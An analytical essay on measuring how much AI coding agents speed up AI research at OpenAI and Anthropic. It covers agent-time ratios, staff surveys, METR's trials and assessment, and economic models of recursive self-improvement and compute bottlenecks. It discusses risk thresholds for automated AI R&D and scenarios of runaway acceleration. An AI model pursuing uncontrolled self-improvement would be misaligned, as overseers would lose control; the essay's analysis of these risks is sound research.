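In September 2026 OpenAI reported that, as of mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI adds up the running time of its coding agents, including any agents they start, and counts every eight hours as a workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'.

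Running time counts useful and wasted effort alike. If a researcher runs six agents on the same script for four hours and keeps the best version, that adds 24 agent-hours, or three agent-workdays, for one script. An agent that watches a training run overnight could add another workday for a task a person would have done by checking a screen a few times. But agents read and type much faster than people, so an hour of well-directed agent work may replace several human hours. The ratio alone can't show which effect is larger. Fortune (2026) nevertheless included it in an account of how AI was accelerating OpenAI's research, and the figure reappeared in OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay about what businesses can now afford to do.

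OpenAI also values the tokens its researchers use at the prices it charges outside customers. It counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. By October the median had reached $2,400 and the 90th percentile $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), an account of OpenAI's November follow-up.

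The typical researcher is unlikely to have got four times as much done in October as in August. OpenAI acknowledges that the value also rises when people switch to a more expensive model, or when the models or the software around them behave differently. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that between November 2025 and June 2026, median token use rose 56-fold among research staff, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. The legal department surely didn't do 13 times as much legal work, which is another reason not to treat growth in use as equal growth in output.

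Heavy use is still some evidence of value, because the chips that run agents could run experiments instead. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. EconoTimes reports that the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. If 40% is the most they would give up, then 60 people with agents are worth about 100 without them, a gain of 1.67 times (100 ÷ 60). The question was hypothetical, but it was at least about the agents' value, and the answer is far below what the token figures might suggest.

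A growing supply of chips confounds all of these counts. With more chips, a company can run more agents for longer, and more experiments, even if the agents haven't improved. Suppose a company doubles its chips while better agents let researchers run 50% more experiments on each chip. The number of experiments triples, but nobody can tell from that total how much of the increase to attribute to the agents. Researchers also tend to use whatever capacity they have. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the chips allocated to that class of model in the training work it tracked had fallen by 59.2%. Work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. Researchers would probably have used new chips just as readily without better agents.

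### Tasks that agents finish

In the same September post, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much direction it may need. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required at least one human intervention.

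OpenAI's November follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, focuses on how often agents finish tasks without help. In October, agents succeeded without help on 46% of tasks that would have taken a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, which a headline such as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) doesn't make clear. Their choices can greatly change the completion rate. For example, an agent with fixed success rates of 80% on easy tasks and 12% on hard ones would finish 23% of its tasks if researchers gave it 16 easy ones and 84 hard ones. If they learned what it is good at and gave it 50 of each, it would finish 46%. Researchers who come to trust an agent may also give it harder work, which would hide some of its improvement. OpenAI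 warns that the figures don't isolate changes in capability, but it believes that researchers have been delegating more difficult tasks over time. The agents have therefore probably improved, though the figures don't show by how much.

Performance also varies a lot by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the second figure as a 75% failure rate. That goes too far, because some of the remaining tasks may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in.

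Anthropic reports a steeper rise in the success rate on its most open-ended tasks, from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. A session counts as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Another Claude model makes that judgment, and it may overrate other Claude models' work. The 76% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because the companies sort tasks differently and use different judges. OpenAI has renewed a proposal that AI labs publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up its own development, which would help most if the labs agreed on definitions.

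Companies also describe individual successes. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic presents the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so although they were useful, they didn't save anyone four years. METR (2026) warns in a July note on measuring AI's contribution to research that such reports are hard to generalize from because they are biased towards successes.

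### Lines of code

Claude wrote 80% or more of Anthropic's newly merged code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. The share measures who typed the code, not who decided what to write, how long the review took or whether the code was needed.

The eightfold rise in code per engineer has the same limits, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A 400-line program may be worse than a 100-line one that does the same job. Anthropic doesn't reward staff for the amount of code they write, so they have no direct reason to inflate it. Many of them thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

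Arithmetic suggests that much of the additional code serves a different purpose from the old code. Suppose research requires coding and other work in fixed proportions, and each takes half of a researcher's time. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would then only double the researcher's output, which would need only twice as much code. A reader of Kwa's post about the eightfold figure made this point. Eight times as much code would therefore mean four times as much for each unit of other work. Some of the extra code may replace other work, as when a researcher tests an idea instead of arguing about it, and some presumably went into low-value "Cadillac tasks".

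### What staff say they gain

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) also surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, survey respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and were 50% more productive as a result. They recalled these figures being 28% and 20% a year earlier.

For each type of task, respondents said they spent slightly less time and produced considerably more. Some spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did. Respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done without Claude. Since Claude assisted with 59% of their work, that is about 16% of everything they did. Anthropic recruited respondents through internal channels and direct outreach, so enthusiasts may have been more likely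 to answer.

By March 2026 the estimates had risen sharply. In a poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as with no AI at all. The question specified the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, a sensible attempt to exclude tasks they took on only because AI was available. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

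Redwood Research wanted Anthropic to state more precisely what it believed about the speed-up and why, or to leave such polls out of its reports if it thought they revealed little. It also suggested that an outside body survey employees and managers. METR (2026) objected similarly to an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used as evidence in its February 2026 risk report. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its framing, small sample and coarse questions, and because people find it hard to judge such things accurately.

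### METR's trials with developers

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their working time by about 20%, but tasks took them about 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do for programmers, because coding agents have improved greatly since then. Its result about self-reports is still relevant. As far as METR knows, no other study has compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure. The error in self-reports has several plausible causes. Waiting for an agent takes less effort than writing code, so the time may feel shorter. People remember the times AI solved a problem in minutes better than the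 hours they spent correcting it. They also never see how long the same task would have taken without AI, and the longer they use agents, the less they have to compare with.

METR ran a second trial in late 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took about 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers avoided the trial or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which removed the tasks on which AI helps most. This problem gets worse as AI improves, and trials also become more expensive because the work without AI takes more effort. Researchers therefore increasingly have to rely on surveys to estimate the current speed-up, even though the first trial showed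 that developers' own estimates can be wrong.

### Speed and value in METR's survey

METR tried to design a better survey. Between February and April 2026, it questioned 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. To measure speed, METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Other questions were about value, such as how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

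The median answer about speed was 3 times, while the medians for the value questions were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had expected this gap because Cadillac tasks inflate speed more than value. It suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys also think in terms of speed. If they do, and the same gap applies, a reported fourfold gain would correspond to 1.9 to 2.7 times as much valuable work. The conversion is very rough, since Anthropic's staff do different work with better models.

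The answers about value may be too high as well. For March 2025, respondents put the value of AI at 1.3 times, but experienced developers in METR's trial around that time were slower with AI than without it. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. Two had public work to check, and METR was confident that both were overstating the change. METR's own staff, who know about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may be better calibrated than everyone else, or they may be overcorrecting for the trial's result.

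The sample is also far from representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR paid about 70% of the participants. METR recommends that AI companies run similar surveys with questions about value, and that they survey managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. Managers see what a team delivered but don't feel the relief of not having to write the code.

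### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside evaluator can avoid some of these problems by looking at results. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

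This is stronger evidence than a staff poll because it is based on what the models can do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports that METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. AP (2026) left out the restriction to well-defined tasks and reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

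Outsiders also can't check the most important step. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the omissions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Anthropic explained that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

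Companies don't always have an interest in high estimates. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public position in August was that the speed-up was not yet twofold, but that the private version of that month's risk report, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under two and described exceeding two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

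According to Cotra, Anthropic employees were informally reporting a gain of about 12 times by the autumn, three times the median in the March poll. Their models had improved in between, but the new figure deserves even more suspicion than the earlier one because it is so large and comes from an informal source.

Google has disclosed a few other kinds of figures. In October 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, an agent that proposes changes to programs, tests them and keeps the improvements. AlphaEvolve made one routine used in training the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. Both figures are old, but the second has an advantage over most of those from OpenAI and Anthropic because it shows how a single improvement affected a whole training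 run.

### The missing figures on papers

AlphaEvolve's result came from testing code, and so did most of the gains that OpenAI and Anthropic describe. Neither company reports how much its researchers gain from literature tools, and the way they collect their figures would make such a gain hard to detect.

OpenAI's breakdown of agent use doesn't separate work on outside papers from work on the company's own experiments. Its September success rates cover only tasks for which it could find a definite outcome. A review of sparse attention has no test comparable to checking whether a program runs, so the rates probably exclude most literature reviews. In OpenAI's June figures, engineering and coding was the largest category of agent output among research and data science staff.

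According to one of those June figures, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accounted for 99.8% of the tokens that the company's AI tools generated for its staff each week. OpenAI doesn't report deep research in ChatGPT separately, but its use would presumably fall within the remaining 0.2%. Token share doesn't measure the value of deep research, and researchers can also ask Codex to look up papers. But a separate literature-review product contributed almost nothing to the growth in OpenAI's token use.

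Anthropic's 2025 survey asked about types of coding task, so it also provides little information about reading papers. The closest category was "code understanding", or having Claude explain the company's own software, which 42% of respondents did every day. In interviews, staff also said they now asked Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague. Like the troubleshooting help at OpenAI, both uses depend mostly on internal information.

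The companies' reports contain even less evidence of AI supplying ideas. Anthropic's staff reported their smallest gains in design and planning, and said they kept high-level thinking for themselves. Design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of coding-agent use in the six months before the survey, but this was planning of software. Models have improved a great deal since the survey. In the 2026 poll, Anthropic reported a single estimate for all of a researcher's output, which could reflect better ideas, faster reading or only faster code.

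METR may already have some of the missing data. It asked its 349 respondents how they divided their working time and how much they used AI for each activity, but says it lacked the capacity to analyse everything it collected. If its list of activities separates reading from other work, the answers could show whether the people who read most for their jobs are among those who gain most from AI.

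## How a partial speed-up of research becomes faster AI progress

When a tool speeds up one research task, AI progress speeds up by less, for three reasons. The task is only part of a researcher's work, limited experiment compute restricts what the extra research output can achieve, and better methods are only part of AI progress. Suppose, for example, that AI researchers spend 10% of their time reading and that a tool makes them read five times as fast.

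### From one faster task to a more productive researcher

Amdahl's law puts the gain in this example at about 9%, on the assumption that every project needs a fixed amount of reading. But people usually do more of a task when it gets cheaper. A more general formula allows for this:

output per researcher = [*s*₁ × *m*₁^(*e*−1) + *s*₂ × *m*₂^(*e*−1) + …]^(1/(*e*−1))

Each *s* is the share of time a task took before, and each *m* is the number of times faster it has become. The elasticity of substitution, *e*, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *e* is 0, the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, like making left and right shoes, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. When *e* is 2, extra reading can replace a good deal of other work, such as experiments whose results are already published. The formula divides by zero when *e* is exactly 1, but its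 result approaches 5^0.1, or about 1.17, as *e* gets close to 1.

The formula assumes that researchers divide their time in the most productive way, so it also predicts how much they would read:

| Elasticity *e* | Output per researcher | Share of time then spent reading | Amount read, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 times | 2% | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 1.17 times | 10% | 5 times |
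| 2 | 1.40 times | 36% | 18 times |

Nobody has measured *e* for reading. But the last row is hard to believe, because it implies that people whose job is to train models spend more than a third of the week on the literature. A value between 0 and 1 seems more likely, which would mean a gain of 9 to 17%.

Kwa used the same formula in July 2026 to estimate uplift at Anthropic, where code output per person had risen eightfold. The calculation assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. It starts from code output because that already reflects how people have rearranged their time. If *e* is 0.5, researchers must be coding 23 times as fast per hour but spending only 17% of their time on it, for an uplift of 2.75. If *e* is 2, they code about five times as fast for 83% of their time, for an uplift of 2.91. The differences in speed and time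 spent nearly cancel when output has risen about eightfold, so the estimate hardly depends on *e*.

The estimated uplift depends much more on how useful the new code is. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 allows for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers' finished changes were somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Adjusting for a factor of 1.83, near the middle of that range, would lower Kwa's estimate to around 2. Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, suspected that the increase in useful code was closer to 2.5 times than eight. If coding is half of the job, that would mean an uplift of only about 1.6.

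The same method would work for reading if an AI company counted how many papers its researchers consult. If reading takes 10% of their time, an eightfold increase in papers consulted would imply about 1.2 times as much output for any *e* between 0.5 and 2. The count would have the same weakness as lines of code, since agents can easily open papers that make no difference to anyone's work.

### Adding experiment compute

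Forecasters often combine people and chips like this:

pace of finding better methods = labour^*a* × compute^(1−*a*)

Labour and compute are multiples of their old levels, and *a* is the labour elasticity, so 1% more labour raises the pace by *a*%. If *a* is one half and the supply of chips stays the same, the pace rises with the square root of researchers' output, and the gains in the example fall to 1.04, 1.08 and 1.18 times.

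The value of one half is an assumption. Redwood Research prefers 0.55 but considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, a 9% gain in researchers' output speeds up the search for better methods by 2.5% to 6%.

The kind of extra labour a tool provides also matters. Redwood Research considers making everyone faster much more valuable than hiring more people of the same quality. If a result takes each person a week to understand, four people working together can't understand it in under two days.

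### Adding bigger training runs

With Redwood Research's split of AI progress, two-thirds from better methods and one-third from added computing power, the last conversion is:

pace of AI progress = ⅔ × pace of finding better methods + ⅓

The whole example then looks like this:

| | *e* = 0 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per researcher | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.40 |
| Pace of finding better methods | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.18 |
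| Pace of AI progress | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.12 |

At these rates, progress that would have taken a year arrives about 10, 19 or 40 days early.

All the inputs are assumptions, and some are generous. The 10% for reading is at the top of the likely range, and a fivefold speed-up leaves little time for checking what the agent wrote. The calculation also assumes that every AI researcher adopts the tool and makes good use of the hours it frees. If reading takes 5% of researchers' time and the tool only doubles their reading speed, AI progress speeds up by less than 1% when *e* is 0.

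Kwa estimates that computing power triples every year. With a labour elasticity of one half, the reading tool speeds up the search for better methods by the same amount as four weeks of that growth if *e* is 0, or about eight weeks if *e* is 1. The tool provides this gain only once, while computing power keeps growing.

### What a true fourfold gain would imply

In response to Anthropic's March 2026 staff poll, which found a fourfold uplift, Redwood Research calculated that AI progress was 1.75 times faster. That is close to the doubling in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic had said that a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about fortyfold. By Redwood Research's formula, a 5.3-fold uplift would be enough, and a fortyfold uplift would make progress more than five times as fast.

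According to the Redwood Research post, learning that the fourfold figure was true would have shortened several of its forecasts. The expected wait for AI to fully automate coding would have dropped from four years to about 1.3, and the wait for it to match people at AI research as a whole from five years to 2.5. The forecasts would have shortened mainly because a true fourfold gain would show that the models were already much closer to these milestones than the original forecasts implied. The faster progress itself accounts for only a small part of the change.

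The author's guess for Anthropic was an uplift of about 1.55, which the formula converts to progress 1.18 times as fast. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 gives 1.44. METR later credited AI with part of Anthropic's doubled pace on well-defined tasks, and Redwood Research's formula would need an uplift of about four to explain that part. The models were better by October than in the spring, so the numbers could all be roughly right for their dates. It's also possible that performance on well-defined tasks improved faster than everything else, or that the formula gives labour too little weight.

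### When better AI speeds up its own improvement

Better AI helps researchers find better methods, which produce better AI. Researchers have modelled this loop to study whether it can sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. Finding new methods gets harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so the acceleration lasts only if the help from better AI grows faster than the difficulty.

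Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this as a product of three elasticities:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better methods) > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which methods improve when research effort rises by 1%. In recent years, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen to a third of its previous level each year, while research inputs have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, which rises by about 4.5 points when the efficiency of methods doubles. The next doubling of efficiency will take longer than the last unless those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

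Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. If uplift went from nothing to fourfold over those 16 points, each point increased it by about 9% on average. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, so on this evidence the loop is too weak to sustain itself. They add that it appears to be getting stronger. The average includes an early period with almost no uplift, so the latest few points could easily have added much more than 9% each.

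The inputs are also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing that much faster than before, the return to research may be below 1 and the required gain per point may be higher.

A loop below the threshold still enlarges any gain that enters it. At 9% per point the product is a little under 0.6, so each improvement leads to another a bit over half as large, and the series adds up to about 2.3 times the original gain. With an uplift of 1.55 instead of four, the total would be about 1.2 times the original. The 4% gain from the reading tool would therefore make methods 5 to 10% more efficient than they would otherwise be. If efficiency triples each year, that lead equals two to five weeks of improvement in methods. The lead would not keep growing, because in these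 models a one-off gain in research effort raises the pace only until the remaining problems become hard enough to offset it.

### Why partial automation usually falls short

In the task formula, if *e* is below 1, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit output, however fast the others become. If AI does a share *s* of the work, the ceiling is (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1−*e*)) times the original output. With *e* at 0.61, a value from one of Epoch AI's models, an unlimited supply of AI doing a tenth of the work could raise research output to at most 1.3 times the original. The ceiling is about 6 times if AI does half the work, and about 370 times if it does 90%. For the loop to keep going, AI therefore has to take over new kinds of work, and not just get faster at the old ones.

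Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit on the methods themselves. AI may be good at improving some parts of model training and poor at improving others. Because total cost is partly the sum of these parts, once the improved parts cost little, the rest make up most of the total. Some parts can also improve only so much. For example, a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. In such cases, they expect "growth spurts", periods in which the loop seems to sustain itself and then stalls.

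According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the range of research tasks AI can do has to grow fast enough, and AI also has to produce more research per chip on the tasks it can already do. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks, and if only the range grows, a fixed number of chips has to be split among more tasks.

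Both rates have to exceed 1 relative to the growth in research effort. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the spread to new tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both rates exceed 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of a runaway acceleration, since the inputs are too uncertain for a precise probability. The more stable finding is that efficiency is the lower of the two rates in 80% of the simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else would.

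Acceleration seems more likely in Tadepalli's model than in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, but the model counts only the compute needed to run AI researchers. It leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments or training, so the true conditions for acceleration are probably harder to meet than the model implies.

The estimate for new tasks is also somewhat doubtful. It assumes that AI can do every task that takes people less than a certain amount of time and none that take longer, and that this cutoff will keep rising as it has on METR's software and research tasks. A good researcher may need ten minutes to decide which two results in a literature review should change a project. Models struggled with that kind of judgement in Epoch AI's tests, though they could complete coding tasks that take people hours. If people still have to do short tasks like this, the human share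 of the work will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli assumes.

### How far thinking can replace chips

The argument over runaway acceleration depends largely on a second elasticity of substitution, between research labour and experiment compute. The formula with the exponent *a* implicitly assumes that this elasticity is 1. If it is below 1, compute caps the pace of research, just as slow tasks cap the pace of a single researcher.

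In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that an explosion in AI progress was possible. They assumed that AI research was fully automated and asked whether the return to research was high enough for progress to accelerate. They estimated that return at between 1 and 4. They also assumed an elasticity of 1 between labour and compute, which Davidson later said was probably a bit too high.

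Even at 1, scarce chips make the condition harder to meet. If the labour elasticity is one half, the return to research has to exceed 2 instead of 1, because half of each gain in labour is lost. Most of the other central estimates that Tadepalli collects fall short: 0.83 from computer chess, about 1.2 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, calculate that allowing for compute cuts the effective return to about a third, which is below 1.

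Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for a lower elasticity in a post for Epoch AI. They knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they pointed to 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that level, they wrote, an acceleration driven by software alone would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Davidson replies to them, gives the highest possible pace for different values, assuming that labour and compute matter equally:

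| Elasticity between labour and compute | Highest possible pace with today's chips |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Davidson is told that estimates from the wider economy correspond to about 0.45 to 0.87. Most of these estimates imply that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make AI software improve even 30 times as fast, which Davidson finds hard to believe. Such researchers could design far better experiments, stop the failing ones early and optimize every part of the system. They could also test ideas at a thousandth of the size, which has no real equivalent in a factory. The factory data also come from fairly small changes in the number of workers per machine and don't cover workers who think faster or better.

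Davidson's most interesting reply is that researchers need experiments, and each experiment takes less compute as methods improve. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the biggest models matter, and these now take more compute. Davidson counters that companies' largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips for ten years, so near-frontier experiments have become scarcer, yet methods have kept improving. This is a good argument against an elasticity near 0, but a weaker one against 0.7, because the number of researchers grew enormously over the same period and could have made up for some of the shortage.

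Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Compute would then hold back only the late stages of an explosion. Davidson tentatively gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on AI companies. They collected wages, headcounts and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If companies respond by using much more compute per employee, that suggests compute and staff can substitute for each other. By this approach, the elasticity is 2.58, which means thinking can easily replace compute.

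But models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by how many such experiments it could buy, their estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If it is 0, more thinking is useless without more large experiments. A runaway acceleration is plausible under the higher estimate, but under the lower one it requires new ideas to get easier to find as methods improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

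The available data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a 2024 press report about OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The definitions may differ, but a gap this large shows that outsiders know little about the most important input.

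The dispute over the elasticity hardly matters for a reading tool, because the tool adds the equivalent of only a few per cent more labour. If researchers' output rises by 9%, the search for better methods speeds up by 4.3% with an elasticity of 1 and by 4.2% with an elasticity of 0.7. Only an elasticity very close to 0 would wipe out the gain. The choice of elasticity makes an enormous difference when labour grows a thousandfold.

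### AI 2027 and its revisions

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made the idea of AI speeding up its own development widely known. Its timelines model gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for an AI that codes better than people. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had. The change came more from better modelling than from new evidence about AI. In particular, the forecasters now expected smaller speed-ups from AI before it fully automates coding.

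In the revised model, automating coding lets a company run its experiments sooner, but this helps less as chips become scarcer. Better research taste gets around the shortage. In the model's fastest scenarios, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of capability quicker than the last. In others, the acceleration fades until the company gets more chips. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of automated coding.

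The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the dates again, moving Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 and Lifland's forecast by a similar amount. Revisions of a year or more in both directions within a few months suggest that these models are imprecise.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. METR assumes, as an educated guess, that AI had automated between a quarter and a half of the work by January 2026, for an uplift of 1.33 to 2 times. The model lets compute keep growing at current rates, so it reaches very capable AI without a feedback loop that could sustain itself on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues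 likewise point out that better AI earns money, which buys more chips and data. Slower software research would delay this but not necessarily prevent it.

### Five researchers on 900 times the labour

In March 2024, Forethought's interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to consider an extreme scenario. Every employee gets 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labour. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing as before, and the copies run on separate chips. The researchers, most of whom expected experiments to be the main constraint, estimated how long the company would take to make several years' worth of ordinary progress.

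| Researcher | Overall pace of progress | Effect of better-designed experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 15% faster |
| 2 | about 3 times | less than the 1.5 to 2 times from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 4 times faster |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times faster |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 10 to 15% faster |

The last column covers only the experimental part of a project. Forethought summarizes the overall guesses as 2 to 20 times, and the researchers stressed how unsure they were. Five researchers from the interviewers' own networks can't represent the field, and they answered before coding agents had changed the work.

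The interviewed researchers' guesses are still a useful check on the formulas. With a labour elasticity of one half, 900 times the labour would make the search for better methods 30 times as fast and AI progress about 20 times as fast. Only the most optimistic researcher guessed that high. AI progress three times as fast would correspond to a labour elasticity of about 0.2. Redwood Research trusts its formula only for increases below about thirtyfold, and the interviews suggest that compute limits research more severely beyond that point.

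One researcher suggested in the interviews that AI could review the entire research literature, which no person can do, and spread ideas quickly across the research community. Forethought reports this as one of the reasons to expect large gains from better experiment design. Another researcher doubted that analysing past experiments gives much guidance about what to try next, and thought many people already choose experiments well.

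The formulas show why using the literature to drop weak ideas could matter more than saving reading time. In the earlier example of a laboratory with a queue of ideas, dropping weak ones produced a fifth more improvements from the same chips. A shortage of compute would not reduce that gain, and AI progress would be about 13% faster, compared with 3 to 6% faster from reading five times as fast in the main example.

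## Less publishing by leading labs and catch-up by trailing developers

Even if reading tools speed up the whole field by only a few per cent, they could help some companies much more than others. The tools can only search what people have written down and made available. Leading AI companies now disclose less about their methods than they used to, while several Chinese developers, whose models are mostly some months behind, still describe theirs in detail. The tools could therefore help trailing developers catch up or help the leaders extend their lead.

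### What AI companies still publish

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and Google's competitors built their businesses on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had become much stricter about publishing research. Seven current and former scientists described heavier vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind refused to release some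 papers, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models.

The blog post *Shifting Tides* reports DeepMind's reply that the new process spares researchers wasted effort by telling them early what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts can be true, because a company could publish 300 papers and withhold only the five that its next model depends on, which a competitor would most like to read. Counting each lab's papers would therefore reveal little about how much its rivals can learn.

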